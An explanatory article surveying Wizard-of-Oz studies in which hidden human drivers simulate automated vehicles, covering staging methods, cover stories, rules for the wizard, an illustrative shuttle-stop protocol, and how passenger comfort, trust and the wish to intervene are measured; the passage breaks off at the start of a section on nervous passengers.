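# Wizard-of-Oz studies of autonomous systems: comfort, explanations and the wish to override

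## What is a Wizard-of-Oz study of an autonomous system?

A Wizard-of-Oz study is an experiment in which a person performs some or all of the functions that participants believe are automated, or have agreed to treat as automated. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which the supposedly magical wizard is an ordinary man using tricks. Researchers call the person who plays the machine the wizard. They first used the method for computers meant to understand speech or typed language. They now also use it for autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, such as cars, robots, and software that makes purchases or fills in forms for its user.

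*Travelers' information need in automated vehicles*, a road study by Brandebusemeyer, Ihme and Bosch run at the German Aerospace Center, shows how a Wizard-of-Oz session goes. The researchers asked each participant to imagine having three free hours and a library book to return. The participant booked an automated shuttle with a phone app, walked to the pick-up point and got into a Volkswagen Passat with a partition between the front and back seats. A display showed the start and end addresses and a notice that the automated driving mode was on. The researchers had explained that the person behind the steering wheel was there only for safety, but that person drove by hand the whole way, about 15 km in half an hour.

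On the return leg the car halted abruptly in a parking lot and stood there for a minute. Later it left the route shown in the app for a detour of about two minutes. Of the 37 people whose data the researchers analysed, 19 saw a reason on the display (for the halt, that the car was synchronising its GPS data), while the other 18 saw only an error notice. When asked at the end, all 37 confirmed that they had believed the car was driving itself. The researchers then told them the truth, a step called debriefing. The halt and the detour are scenarios, which are scripted situations staged the same way for each participant.

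Participants in a Wizard-of-Oz study sometimes know about the simulation beforehand. At other times the experimenter mildly deceives them to encourage natural behaviour, according to the essay *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* by John F. Kelley, who named the method. Stanford researchers took 35 people out in an ordinary car with a partition around the driver. The consent form stated that a licensed driver would operate the vehicle at all times, but eight of the 35 still believed that they had ridden in a fully autonomous car, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Testing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Suspension of Disbelief*.

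### From understanding speech to making decisions

The practice is older than its name. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) traces it to Erdmann and Neal, who tested the concept of a self-service airline ticket kiosk in 1971. The best-known early case is the "listening typewriter", a machine that would put dictated words on a screen. Speech recognition was not good enough to build one, so Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz simulated it in *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter* (1983). A concealed typist did the recognising, according to *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor* (Murray, Arnott and colleagues). Participants dictated letters either word by word or in running speech, to versions with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 5,000 words or no limit. Some versions were at least as good as handwriting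 or ordinary dictation, even on first use. Before such a recogniser existed, the researchers concluded that word-by-word dictation with a large vocabulary might be enough for a useful product.

Kelley named the method in 1983, in work on a calendar program that people could operate by typing ordinary English. Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg explained the reasons for using it in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993). People adjust their language to whoever they are talking to, as they do with children or foreigners, so recordings of human conversation don't reliably show what someone will type to a computer. Studying existing programs doesn't solve this, because users adapt to each program's limits and the researcher ends up documenting those limits. The group therefore argued for simulation, and collected about 150 dialogues, most of them with simulated systems such as a travel agency, a hi-fi shop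 and a wine adviser. Each participant received an open task, or scenario, with more than one acceptable outcome. In vehicle studies, the script usually fixes the machine's behaviour and leaves the participant's response open.

In nearly all of this early work, the wizard interpreted the user's input for the system, and in later studies the wizard also carried out the system's actions. Horizon CDT's *Performing the Wizards of Oz* (2020) describes a study of a voice-controlled cleaning robot in which the wizard listened to a request and then steered the robot as asked. Habibovic, Andersson and colleagues seated a wizard at a second steering wheel and set of pedals in a driving simulator, so that 17 test drivers experienced a car that drove itself. The drivers could order it to, for instance, overtake or take the next exit. Sirkin, Baltodano and colleagues (2016), in *Embodied Design Improvisation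 for Autonomous Vehicles*, also used a wizard with a simulator. They had the car drive badly on purpose, drifting within its lane or coming too close to the vehicle ahead, while 12 design experts sat in the driver's seat.

If a listening typewriter mishears a word, the user can correct it, but a car that decides to leave its route changes the passenger's situation. The passenger may dislike the decision even if it is sensible, and the decision may be wrong even if the car carries it out smoothly. When the wizard makes such decisions, researchers can study whether people accept them, want them explained or want to undo them. These questions are harder to study than the older ones when participants are only pretending. Dahlbäck and his co-authors thought that someone pretending to buy a holiday will still use pronouns naturally, but may not weigh the alternatives as a real buyer would.

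### Comfort, trust and the ways of stepping in

Comfort is a subjective state of ease. It depends on physical factors, such as motion and noise, and psychological ones, such as feeling safe and knowing what comes next. The halt in the parking lot could reduce comfort in both ways. Trust is the belief that the system will do what a person needs in an uncertain situation. Comfort and trust often go together, but a passenger may be confident that the car will arrive and still feel sick during the ride.

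An explanation is information about what the system is doing, why it is doing it, or what it will do next. The message about GPS data explained why, and a notice of an upcoming left turn would explain what comes next.

A person intervenes when they change what the system does, whether by stopping it, correcting it, redirecting it or taking over. An override is an intervention that cancels or replaces a decision the system has already made. For example, a passenger overrides the car by ordering it back to the original route after it has begun a detour. Asking it to park at the next opportunity is an intervention but not an override. The vehicle can also initiate a change of control by sending a take-over request, which is a signal for the driver to resume driving.

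Human oversight is more demanding than any of these. It means that a named person can understand, monitor, correct and stop a system, and has the competence and authority to do so. With a stop button, the passenger in the Passat could override the car, but she would not be overseeing it, because she sits behind a partition and has no training and no responsibility for the vehicle.

How much of the driving a car does determines what the person in it may or must do. The usual measure is the scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

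| SAE level | Name | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns or helps briefly at most | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road all the time |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under set conditions | Takes over on request |
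| 4 | High driving automation | Drives within set areas or conditions and can stop safely by itself | Has no driving duty there |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives wherever a person could | Has no driving duty |

The German Aerospace Center simulated Level 4 automation. Passengers in its study had no duty to step in, so any urge to do so was a preference, whereas stepping in when needed is part of a Level 2 driver's job. Results from one level therefore cannot be assumed to hold at another. Some older papers also number the levels differently. Habibovic and her co-authors use the levels of the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, where level 4 already means a fully automated vehicle.

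### Simulators, online surveys and real vehicles

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from driving simulators, where researchers can control the road, the weather and the other traffic, and record every movement of the wheel. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, compared such driving data from 24 people with their questionnaire answers. Researchers can also use simulators to study situations that would be too dangerous to create in real traffic. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) used one with 48 licensed drivers to study silent failures, in which the driving system fails without warning.

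Simulators are less realistic than real cars. Sirkin and his co-authors note that they struggle to reproduce the forces on the body, changing light and weather, and unpredictable traffic. Participants also know that nothing can hit them. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) points out that simulators are even less realistic for blind passengers, because most work mainly through vision and leave out much of the sound, motion and smell of a street. Still, *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating* (2018) cites several studies in which simulated driving predicted real driving to a considerable degree. That literature developed around people who were driving, though, and people being driven by a machine have different things to react to. *Driver Behavior in Conditional Automation* reports a small comparison in which 29 drivers in a simulator and nine in a Wizard-of-Oz car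 differed in how they monitored the road. This is a reason for care, but nine drivers are too few to establish how large the difference is.

Online surveys go further in the same direction. Participants read about a situation or watch it on video and then rate it. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) showed 74 people in the United States videos of a simulated automated vehicle. The paper's reasons for this choice were that it could reach a wider range of people and that the real technology was hard to obtain. Such surveys are inexpensive and show everyone the same event. But participants don't feel the car brake, and they can only report that they would have grabbed the wheel, not actually do it.

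Trials with real automated vehicles need no pretence, and participants feel real motion. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) covers eight such studies in Germany with 144 participants, who rode in an automated shuttle or a converted Audi. The law required a safety operator on board, who could take over in the Audi by pressing a button. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, in *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, surveyed 119 people after a shuttle ride in mixed traffic on which the safety steward stayed "hidden". So a passenger in a real trial may well share the vehicle with a person who is there for safety, as the passengers in the Passat thought they were doing. However, researchers can't control events in these trials. The software drives the vehicle at the speed its permit allows, and an interesting mistake may never occur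 while a participant is aboard.

A Wizard-of-Oz study on the road combines features of a simulator study and a real trial. The motion, the street and the other road users are real, but the researcher can still decide that the car will stop for no visible reason at a given spot. The study can also fit into participants' daily lives. *A Wizard of Oz Study on Passengers' Experiences of a Robo-Taxi Service* (2020) gave ten people the use of a supposedly driverless taxi for a week, and they took 33 rides. However, researchers cannot control the surrounding traffic, and the wizard must be able to drive like a machine, in the same way each time. Samples also tend to be small because every participant needs a car, a route and at least one member of staff.

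### Why researchers still simulate machines that exist

In 2016 Habibovic and her co-authors could justify the method just by noting that highly automated test vehicles were rare and independent researchers had little access to them. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and anyone can try a computer use agent, an AI program that clicks, types and scrolls in ordinary software to do what a user asks. Access is still a problem for many university groups, as the 2026 video study shows, but it is no longer the main reason to use the method.

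A better reason to use a wizard is that researchers cannot control when a working system makes mistakes. To learn whether an explanation calms people after a sudden stop, a researcher needs the same stop for those who get the explanation and those who do not. A commercial taxi may brake hard for one rider in fifty, each time for a different cause. Similarly, a computer use agent given the same request twice may take different routes through a website, so somebody has to script a wrong purchase if every participant is to face the same one. Using a wizard is also safer, because it can create the appearance of a lapse while a competent driver keeps control of the car.

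Real machines can sometimes follow a script as well. In *passengers in the autonomous shuttle want to speak to a human*, Coburg University of Applied Sciences reports test rides for 25 members of the public in a fully automated shuttle with no staff on board. The organisers staged heavy braking at a crosswalk, and kept the rides safe by holding them on a company's closed premises, away from traffic. A group with such a site and shuttle has less reason to use a hidden driver.

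The case for the method remains strong for designs that no one has built. Schlögl and his co-authors interviewed 20 researchers and designers, 13 of whom said they used the method to explore ideas before implementing them. Habibovic's group compared three ways of giving orders to a self-driving car: by touchscreen, by finger gestures on a pad and by moving the gear stick. The car could not obey any of them, so the wizard carried out the orders. Smashing Magazine's *Unmasking The Magic* (2025) recommends the method to designers of AI agents, where the point that Dahlbäck and his co-authors made about existing programs also applies. People who use today's agents have already learned what to check and what not to ask for, so their habits are weak evidence of how much they would want to supervise an agent that made fewer or different mistakes.

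## How is a human-operated machine made to pass for an autonomous one?

The partitioned car from Stanford, which Sonia Baltodano and her colleagues introduced in 2015 as the Real Road Autonomous Driving Simulator (RRADS), is one of the simplest set-ups. The partition is a sheet of foam board two centimetres thick, held up with gaffer tape, and the driver behind it can still use the pedals, gear lever and mirrors. The participant sits in the front passenger seat, facing a second steering wheel that does nothing. According to Sirkin and colleagues, even this dummy wheel suggests to participants that they are more than passengers and helps them go along with the illusion.

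RRADS needs two wizards. One drives, while the other sits in the back, watches the participant through a camera and operates the interface being tested. On the Stanford rides, the interface signalled each manoeuvre just before it happened by tilting the floor, vibrating the seat back or inflating a cushion behind the shoulders. Participants guessed the coming manoeuvre earliest with the tilting floor, but their trust in the car was high with every device and did not differ significantly between devices. The researchers suspected that the driver's steady, cautious style had masked any differences in the devices' effects on trust.

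A participant who grabs a dummy wheel has no effect on the car. *Marionette* (2017) describes a cheap, portable system for studying participants' attempts to intervene. It links the wizard's driving controls with the participant's in both directions, so the participant also receives signals about what the car is doing. The system suits studies of partial automation.

To study how people resume driving, researchers need a car that the participant can drive. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, used a Volvo XC90 with an extra steering wheel and pedals hidden from the participant in the middle of the back seat. Thirty Volvo employees sat in the normal driver's seat on a ring road in Gothenburg. They drove part of each lap by hand and handed over to the "autopilot", who was really the wizard in the back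 seat, for four to six minutes at a time. One second after a take-over request, only 8% of their gaze was on the road ahead, because most of them were looking at the display that showed the request. Their attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to return to normal.

The wizard's endurance limits what researchers can study with such a car. In slides on what appears to be the same study, Streubel (2020) explains that automated and manual stretches alternated because the wizard's time was limited. Researchers can use a set-up like this to study handovers, but not how someone behaves after two hours of doing nothing.

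In October 2026, Dargahi Nobari, Motal and colleagues at TU Dortmund University published *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform for Research*, which describes a design that simulates only the driving. Their electric shuttle, PAULA, has nine passenger seats and a wall between the passengers and the driver. The wall also blocks the view through the windscreen, so three monitors on it show the road ahead live. Without them, passengers might feel uneasy because they could not see ahead, and the researchers could mistake this for unease about automation.

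All the systems in PAULA that monitor or communicate with passengers are real. Depth cameras, thermal cameras and laser scanners record where people sit and how they move. Two of the seats also have a radar that detects heartbeat and breathing from tiny chest movements. In a first test with four people sitting calmly, the combined sensors had an average error of less than one breath and about two heartbeats per minute. Researchers can use this equipment to study, for example, whether a shuttle without staff would detect that a passenger is unwell, and how passengers respond when it offers help. They cannot use PAULA to judge how safely an automated shuttle drives, because a human driver brakes and judges gaps in traffic differently.

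The Dortmund group also built a full-size copy of the passenger compartment in a laboratory, with the same sensors but no motion. In the group's example study, 16 participants sat through critical events in this copy, sometimes with actors playing quiet fellow passengers. The group did not directly measure whether the participants felt that a machine was driving. It plans to run matching studies in the copy and in the moving shuttle, which would show how much the missing motion matters.

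All these vehicles hide the driver from people inside. For an experiment with pedestrians and cyclists, Sirkin and his co-authors hid the driver from people outside by using a costume that looked like an empty car seat. The driver steered with the bottom of the wheel and saw out through thin black fabric around the headrest. A real self-driving car would have been less useful because California required a person in the driver's seat, and pedestrians might have thought that person was driving. With a hidden driver, the researchers could also vary how the car drove. On one day the driver approached a crosswalk faster, stopped later and then lurched forward just as someone was about to cross.

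### Cover stories and false displays

Researchers use a cover story to explain whatever they cannot hide. In the Volvo, the wizard's head and shoulders were visible from the front seat, so the researchers told participants that this person was supervising the automation and would step in only if needed. The German Aerospace Center gave a similar account of the person at the wheel of its Passat. Such a story is convincing because it is partly true, since the wizard is responsible for everyone's safety. It also explains why the wizard sits still and stares at the road.

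The cover story can change the result, though. Some participants in the Volvo looked away from the road for almost an entire automated stretch, in one case for about five minutes. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that the supposed safety supervisor may have made people feel safe enough to do this. The same problem would be worse in a study of when people want to take control, since a participant who thinks a professional is ready to brake has less reason to intervene.

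RRADS also had a visible wizard. The researchers introduced the person in the back seat as someone monitoring the autonomous system, and many participants concluded that this person was partly controlling the car remotely. When the car backed up at a construction site, one participant could not tell whether the car or the person in the back had decided to do so. Answers about trust in a machine are hard to interpret when the participant thinks a human is helping to control it.

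Staging also has to cover the minutes before and after the ride. At Stanford, the driver was already behind the partition when a researcher led the participant to the car from the passenger side. After the ride, the researcher opened the participant's door and made conversation while the driver drove off unseen. The researchers had each device "greet" the participant at the start only to check that it worked, but several participants later named this greeting as a reason for trusting the car.

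A false display of whether the automation is on makes the change of driver look like a change of mode. In the Volvo, a tone and the message "Autopilot available" signalled that the participant could hand over control. When the participant held down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds, a voice announced "Autopilot active" and the instrument display changed. Shortly before the automated stretch ended, another tone sounded and a red bar began to shrink, giving the participant six seconds to press the same buttons. The voice then said "Drive the car". Participants practised the procedure beforehand.

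These signals support the illusion and also prevent moments when two people try to steer at once or nobody does. Spoken messages are not precise enough for this. In the Stanford simulator, drivers who heard the car say "I have control now" sometimes asked whether they could let go of the wheel, because the sentence took a second or two and they could not tell exactly when the car had taken over. A chime with a sharp onset solved the problem.

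For ethical reasons, the Dortmund group tells passengers as they board that there is a driver, who then stays out of sight and does not talk to them. The group still expects the impression of automated driving to build up during the ride. Dargahi Nobari and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Distler and others in which the shuttle really was automated and its supervisor was disguised as another passenger. The researchers simulated the booking. Participants thought that they were ordering the shuttle automatically, but an operator waited for the order and sent the vehicle by hand.

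### Rules for the wizard

To pass for a machine, the Stanford driver had to stay in character through school zones and past emergency vehicles, wear clothes that did not rustle, and occasionally hold in a sneeze. To make a study repeatable, researchers need written rules for what the wizard does and notices, as well as a skilled actor.

Rules for the wizard's actions are easier to write than rules for what the wizard may notice. Rules for actions pair each trigger with one response, such as a fixed sentence when the passenger asks for the arrival time. But a person playing a machine notices far more than the machine would. A driver who sees on camera that a passenger is frightened may unintentionally brake more softly at the next corner, and a wizard who understands mumbled speech makes a voice interface look better than it would be. The remedy is to narrow what reaches the wizard, for instance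 by passing on only commands from a fixed list. In the week-long robo-taxi study, passengers had to say a set wake word before speaking to the car, and the driver answered as a commercial voice assistant would. PAULA's driver has a camera view of the passengers for safety, so a protocol for that shuttle should specify what the driver may act on from that view.

Timing can also give a wizard away. In the Stanford simulator, one wizard typed the car's replies and a program read them aloud. The delay of about ten seconds was long enough for participants to wonder whether the car had heard them. The researchers suggest a short acknowledgement, such as "let me find out", while the wizard types the rest. Prepared replies are faster, and software can delay each one by the same interval. A researcher who plays a computer use agent has the same timing problem with every click.

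Wizards also make mistakes, and researchers can only correct for the ones they record. *WoZ Way* (Martelaro and Ju, 2017) presents a system for running such studies remotely, in which the wizard controls a car's voice and screens over the internet and a server keeps a time-stamped log. PAULA can record signals from the vehicle alongside the sensor data, so a researcher could check afterwards whether the driver braked equally hard for every participant. Such records let researchers exclude faulty trials and state why. Pipkorn and her co-authors, for example, dropped four of their 120 video segments, all from one participant, because the session had departed from the protocol.

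Many researchers have not reported such checks. Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction published between 2001 and 2011. About 91% limited what the wizard could do or say, but only 11% limited what the wizard could recognise. Only 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand, and 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's errors. Riek proposed reporting guidelines in response. Some researchers may have trained their wizards without reporting it, but readers need that information to tell whether a difference between two groups came from the robot's design or from the person operating it.

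### A worked example: the shuttle that stops for no visible reason

The following protocol is an illustration that nobody has run. Suppose researchers have a quiet private road and a shuttle with a hidden driver. They want to know whether an explanation after an unexplained stop makes people more comfortable and less inclined to intervene, and whether the shuttle should offer it unprompted or wait until someone asks. The consent form says that a person on board can brake at any time, but not that this person does all the driving.

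Each participant takes a practice ride without incident and then three rides with one stop each, under three conditions:

- **No explanation.** The screen goes on showing the route and the words "Automated driving active".
- **Automatic explanation.** Two seconds after the shuttle comes to rest, the screen also shows "Sensor check in progress. The journey will continue shortly."
- **Explanation on request.** A button marked "Why have we stopped?" appears on the screen after two seconds, and pressing it brings up the same message.

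The wording is identical in both explanation conditions, so only the way people receive it differs. The on-board computer controls the screen, and the wizard does not know which condition is running. A wizard who knew might brake a little more gently when no explanation was coming.

Three conditions can be ordered in six ways. With 36 participants, six people get each order, and each condition comes first for 12 people, second for 12 and third for 12. The stop should be at a different place on each ride so that participants do not learn to expect it, and balancing the orders keeps any one place from favouring a condition. Even so, later stops will be less surprising than the first, and someone who has read about a sensor check on the first ride will probably assume another one on the second. The researchers should therefore also compare the first rides alone, although that leaves only 12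 people per condition. If surprise matters most, it is better to give each person a single condition, as the German Aerospace Center did with its GPS message, and to recruit more people.

When the shuttle reaches a set point on the road, the wizard hears a tone in an earpiece and brakes from 20 km/h at about 2 m/s². At that rate the shuttle stops in just under three seconds, over roughly 8 metres. Passengers will feel this clearly but should not be thrown forward. The shuttle then stands for 30 seconds, long enough for people to wonder why and to use the request button. Before the study begins, the wizard practises until ten stops in a row fall between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s².

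Passengers also have a red stop button, which works in all conditions. Staff explain that it keeps a stationary shuttle in place and makes a moving one halt at the next safe place, and everyone tries it on the practice ride. A press during the stop counts as an intervention, and a press after the shuttle has pulled away counts as both an intervention and an override.

| What happens | What the wizard does | What goes into the log |
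|---|---|---|
| The shuttle reaches the trigger and the road is clear | Brakes as practised, waits 30 seconds, pulls away | Time, position, deceleration |
| A person or vehicle near the trigger could explain a stop | Drives on and stops at a reserve position | Reason for the change |
| A passenger speaks to the shuttle | Does not respond | Time and words |
| A passenger looks upset on camera but presses nothing | Continues, unless there is a medical or safety concern | Time and the wizard's note |
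| A passenger presses the stop button | Stays put, or halts at the next safe place | Time since the shuttle came to rest |
| A real hazard appears | Drops the script and drives safely | Ride marked as a deviation |

Two minutes after the shuttle pulls away, passengers rate their comfort and trust from 0 to 10 on the screen. They then report whether they wanted to stop the shuttle or get out at any point. This question is necessary because people may want to press the stop button and still not do it. It comes late because asking sooner would suggest the idea to them. Passengers who press the button answer the same questions once the shuttle has stopped, and they stay in the analysis. With thirty-six passengers there may be only a handful of presses, in which case the comparison will depend mostly on the ratings.

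In the on-request condition, the researchers also record who asks and how quickly. They should compare everyone in that condition, including those who never asked, with the passengers in the other conditions. People who ask may be the most worried to begin with, so comparing only them would make the explanation look less helpful than it was.

After the last ride and before the debriefing, a researcher asks what the participant thinks caused the stops and who or what was driving. The researcher then explains that a person drove the shuttle, that the stops were planned and that there was no sensor check, and says why the study needed each pretence. The participant can then ask questions and withdraw the recordings. Even if the researchers follow the Dortmund group and tell passengers about the driver at the start, they have to disclose the invented sensor check. Otherwise people would go home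 believing they had learned something about how automated shuttles fail.

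## When do people feel at ease with an automated vehicle, and how is that measured?

The shuttle protocol measures comfort with a single rating from 0 to 10. *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving* (Peng, Horn and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a framework with a physical and a psychological layer, based on a two-hour online workshop in July 2021. Nine researchers with long experience of automated vehicles wrote down words for comfortable and uncomfortable rides in a taxi, bus or train, and then discussed what changes when no human is driving. Peng, Horn and colleagues sorted the words into groups and developed the framework from the discussion.

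The physical layer covers the forces on the body, vibration, noise, temperature and the seat. The psychological layer covers trust, feeling safe, privacy, freedom to do other things, awareness of what is happening around the vehicle, whether the ride meets expectations and whether the driving feels natural. Driving style, the road and the traffic affect both layers. Hard braking, for example, throws a passenger forward, interrupts her reading and may make her doubt the car.

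The experts had more words for discomfort than for comfort. For automated vehicles, the words fell into ten categories of discomfort and seven of comfort. This alone proves little because people have a larger vocabulary for negative emotions in general, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Their better argument draws on how psychologists often describe feelings, by how pleasant they are and how aroused, or keyed up, the person is. "Anxious" and "tense" are unpleasant and high in arousal, while "calm" and "content" are pleasant and low in arousal. If a car stops frightening its passenger, her arousal drops, but she may end up bored or indifferent rather than comfortable.

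In the framework, trust contributes to comfort, but other factors, such as motion sickness or embarrassment, can outweigh it. One expert described the embarrassment of sitting in an automated car that waits behind an obstacle while human drivers go around it. That passenger may fully trust the car not to hit anything and still want to get out. People can also enjoy riding in a car they do not trust if they believe someone on board is ready to brake.

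The framework is best read as a set of hypotheses, because it comes from a small group of experts who all became the paper's co-authors, and it doesn't weight the factors by importance.

### Four ways to measure comfort

Comfort changes during a ride and has several causes, so no single instrument captures all of it.

| Instrument | What researchers learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the ride | How the passenger sums up the ride, in a form that is easy to compare | When comfort changed, and whatever the passenger has forgotten or prefers not to admit |
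| Slider or handset during the ride | When discomfort rises and falls | The reason, and how the passenger would have felt without the task of reporting |
| Interview | Reasons, in the passenger's own words | Brief changes, and how common a feeling is, since people talk about what the interviewer brings up |
| Bodily signals, such as heart rate | Signs of stress from moment to moment, with no effort by the passenger | Quiet contentment, and whether a reaction is fear, excitement or something unrelated to the ride |

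Bodily signals are better at detecting discomfort than comfort, though they may look like the most objective of the four. A jump in pulse when a truck cuts in is at least a hint that something is wrong, but a contented passenger's pulse may be no different from a bored passenger's. People also differ in how strongly their bodies react.

Another drawback of handsets is that reporting comfort continuously may change it. Two of the workshop experts pointed out that people who are comfortable may not notice their comfort. A passenger who has to report it must therefore attend to something she might otherwise ignore.

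Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025), in *TRUCE-AV*, combined several measures in a driving simulator. Thirty-one people each took two automated drives of 11 to 12 minutes, with events such as a pedestrian crossing the road, a truck overtaking unexpectedly, and heavy rain with fog. Participants held a device with a lever and pressed it harder the more uncomfortable they felt. The device recorded their discomfort 300 times a second on a scale from 0 to 100. After each event or quiet stretch, a prompt appeared on the console, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 while the car drove on. They gave ten ratings on the first drive and seven on the second. A wearable sensor also measured heart rate, and software estimated gaze and emotions from a video of the face.

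All these recordings and the simulator's log of the car's speed and the positions of nearby vehicles had time stamps, so the researchers could put everything on one timeline. Users of the dataset can see how a person moved the lever in the seconds around the truck's manoeuvre and how that person voted afterwards. The lever data show when discomfort began and how long it lasted, whereas the vote records only the level of trust after the event.

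The team drew straight lines between votes to get a trust value for every moment. Suppose a participant votes 9, a truck cuts in a minute later, and the participant then votes 5. The filled-in data will show trust falling steadily during the minute before the truck appeared. The original votes are therefore safer than the filled-in data for studying sudden events.

Discomfort and trust moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.73 on the first drive and −0.97 on the second, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The link may be weaker in a real vehicle, because the simulator did not move and participants' motion sickness averaged only about 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the causes of discomfort that leave trust intact were mostly missing. Bhalla and colleagues also do not state whether the correlations compare people or events. This matters because a group's average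 comfort and trust can move together even when an individual's do not.

The team also trained models to predict both ratings from heart rate, gaze and facial expression. The best model for comfort explained only about 17% of the variation in discomfort. The best model for trust predicted the correct score out of ten in 94% of cases, but this figure probably overstates its accuracy. The models were trained on ten-second windows that started a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows were almost identical, and the paper does not report testing the models on people whose data they had not seen. A model could therefore score well by recognising a particular person at a particular moment, though the comfort model did poorly even with this advantage.

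### A Wizard-of-Oz ride through Delft

Simulators leave out most of the physical layer, which a road study can include. In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?* (2026), Peng, Öztürk and colleagues report interviews with 27 people aged 61 to 88 who had just ridden in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, an electric Nissan van. Wooden shields covered with dark fabric hid the driver and blocked the side windows, and three screens showed live video of the road instead. The ride took about 20 minutes and followed a 7 km loop on public roads in and around Delft. The speed limit was 50 km/h for three-quarters of the route and 100 km/h for the rest, which was motorway.

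Four trained drivers took turns as the wizard, with instructions to drive as smoothly as possible, brake gently and keep a large distance from other road users. The researchers introduced them to passengers as safety drivers who would deal with emergencies. A recorded voice announced when the "autopilot" was on, and a small monitor showed the mode, which the driver controlled from a laptop. After the ride, each passenger had a half-hour interview and then a debriefing.

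*Exploring user comfort in automated driving*, an earlier account of the method by Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2023), reports that the researchers also recruited ten younger people, with an average age of 28. The 2026 paper leaves them out because the two groups were so unequal in size, so it does not show whether any finding is specific to older people. One passenger guessed that younger people would mind less if there were no human in the car, but the published interviews are not enough to tell whether she was right.

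The researchers labelled each interview passage by its content and grouped the labels into themes. Three of them labelled the first seven interviews and compared their work, and the lead author then labelled the rest. They arrived at nine themes, grouped under vehicle, environment and human factors. Their questions were based on the 2024 framework and asked directly about trust, safety and how natural the driving felt, so it is unsurprising that passengers talked about these topics. The two new themes were how capable passengers thought the vehicle was and how their feelings changed during the ride.

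All 27 passengers talked about driving style, and most found it smooth, cautious and anticipatory. Sixteen mentioned the distance to other road users, and they linked comfort and safety mainly to a generous distance. Passengers disliked late braking and wanted the van to slow down more for speed bumps. They also judged the van's abilities by how it drove. It seemed competent when it slowed early for a pedestrian, but like a distracted human driver when it reacted late to a traffic light. The person actually driving the van may have been distracted at that moment.

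Ten passengers talked about the safety driver's role, and many found this person's presence reassuring. One said she would have been less comfortable if she had not known there was a man in the car. Comfort that depends on a safety driver would not extend to a car without one.

Other comments were about the equipment. The rides took place in summer, and the van had no air conditioning. Twenty passengers mentioned the screens, which made some of them dizzy, and the seat over the rear axle exaggerated every bump. Yet nine passengers described both comfort and discomfort. One felt a bit dizzy and noticed that the van detected the bumps too late, but still called the ride "quite comfortable". This supports the framework's claim that comfort and discomfort are not two ends of one scale, at least when the discomfort is mild. Passengers may also have forgiven the heat and the flickering screens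 because they knew they were in an experiment.

The finding is hard to reconcile with the definition of comfort that Peng and colleagues propose from the interviews, which is the absence of negative states together with the presence of ease. Dizziness would normally count as a negative state, so the definition fits their data only if the term covers emotions such as fear and worry but not bodily complaints.

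Many passengers knew the route, which helped them anticipate what the van would do. One said that whenever she felt uneasy, she could tell from the surroundings that the ride was nearly over. A visitor to Delft might have found the same ride less comfortable. Busy streets made passengers more watchful. Two found the motorway riskier because of its speed, while two others distrusted the vehicle more in complicated town traffic.

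**Human factors.** Twenty-three passengers described positive feelings, such as safety, relaxation or calm, and nine described negative ones. For many, the unease was strongest at the start and faded as the situation became familiar. Some said they "had to" trust the vehicle because they could not take control. This is closer to resignation than to trust in the framework's sense, but both might get the same score on a rating scale.

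A passenger's willingness to read or work, which researchers sometimes treat as a sign of comfort, may be an unreliable sign, because a passenger who looks out of the window instead may be either anxious or content. In the interviews, twelve passengers talked about keeping watch, and some would do so even though they could hardly have intervened. Watching was sometimes reassuring in itself. One man did not want to work in the car because he was enjoying the ride.

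Twenty-one passengers talked about communication or control. Fourteen wanted to understand the vehicle's decisions, such as whether the route was fixed, how the van detected traffic lights and why it had overtaken a truck. Five wanted to know its current state, such as its speed, and one missed the sound of the indicator. Eight wanted some influence over the driving. Five of these spoke of stepping in, for example if the vehicle overlooked an object or someone hacked it, and said an override button would have made them more comfortable by giving them a sense of control. Four wanted choices, such as a calmer style in corners. Another passenger expected to be comfortable with no controls at all. The van had no override button, so the study could not observe whether passengers would use one.

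The study also provides weaker evidence about driving style than the number of comments suggests. Every driver was instructed to drive gently, so no passenger could compare a gentle ride with a brisk one. The instructions are also slightly uncertain, because the 2023 paper lists "accelerating quickly" among them, while the 2026 paper lists smooth acceleration.

*Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving* (Peng, 2024) reports that people in a driving simulator found two human-like driving styles, one defensive and one aggressive, more comfortable than a robotic style. Participants, including thrill-seekers, rated the defensive style highest. But gentler driving is not always better. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Hartwich and others (2018) in which drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred an automated style faster than their own. They also cite a test-track study by Carlowitz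 and others in which passengers accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was giving way to an unexpected pedestrian.

### Nervous passengers with a human driver

Much of the unease in Delft might have arisen in any car that someone else was driving. The best check among these studies is *User Evaluation of Passenger Assistance System Concepts on Public Highways* (Ittner, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2021), in which the passengers knew that a human was driving. It tested 19 people who had described themselves in a survey as nervous or easily uncomfortable passengers. Each sat in the front passenger seat for four rides of about half an hour on a German motorway. The driver, an employee of the research company, posed as another participant and pretended to fill in the questionnaires.

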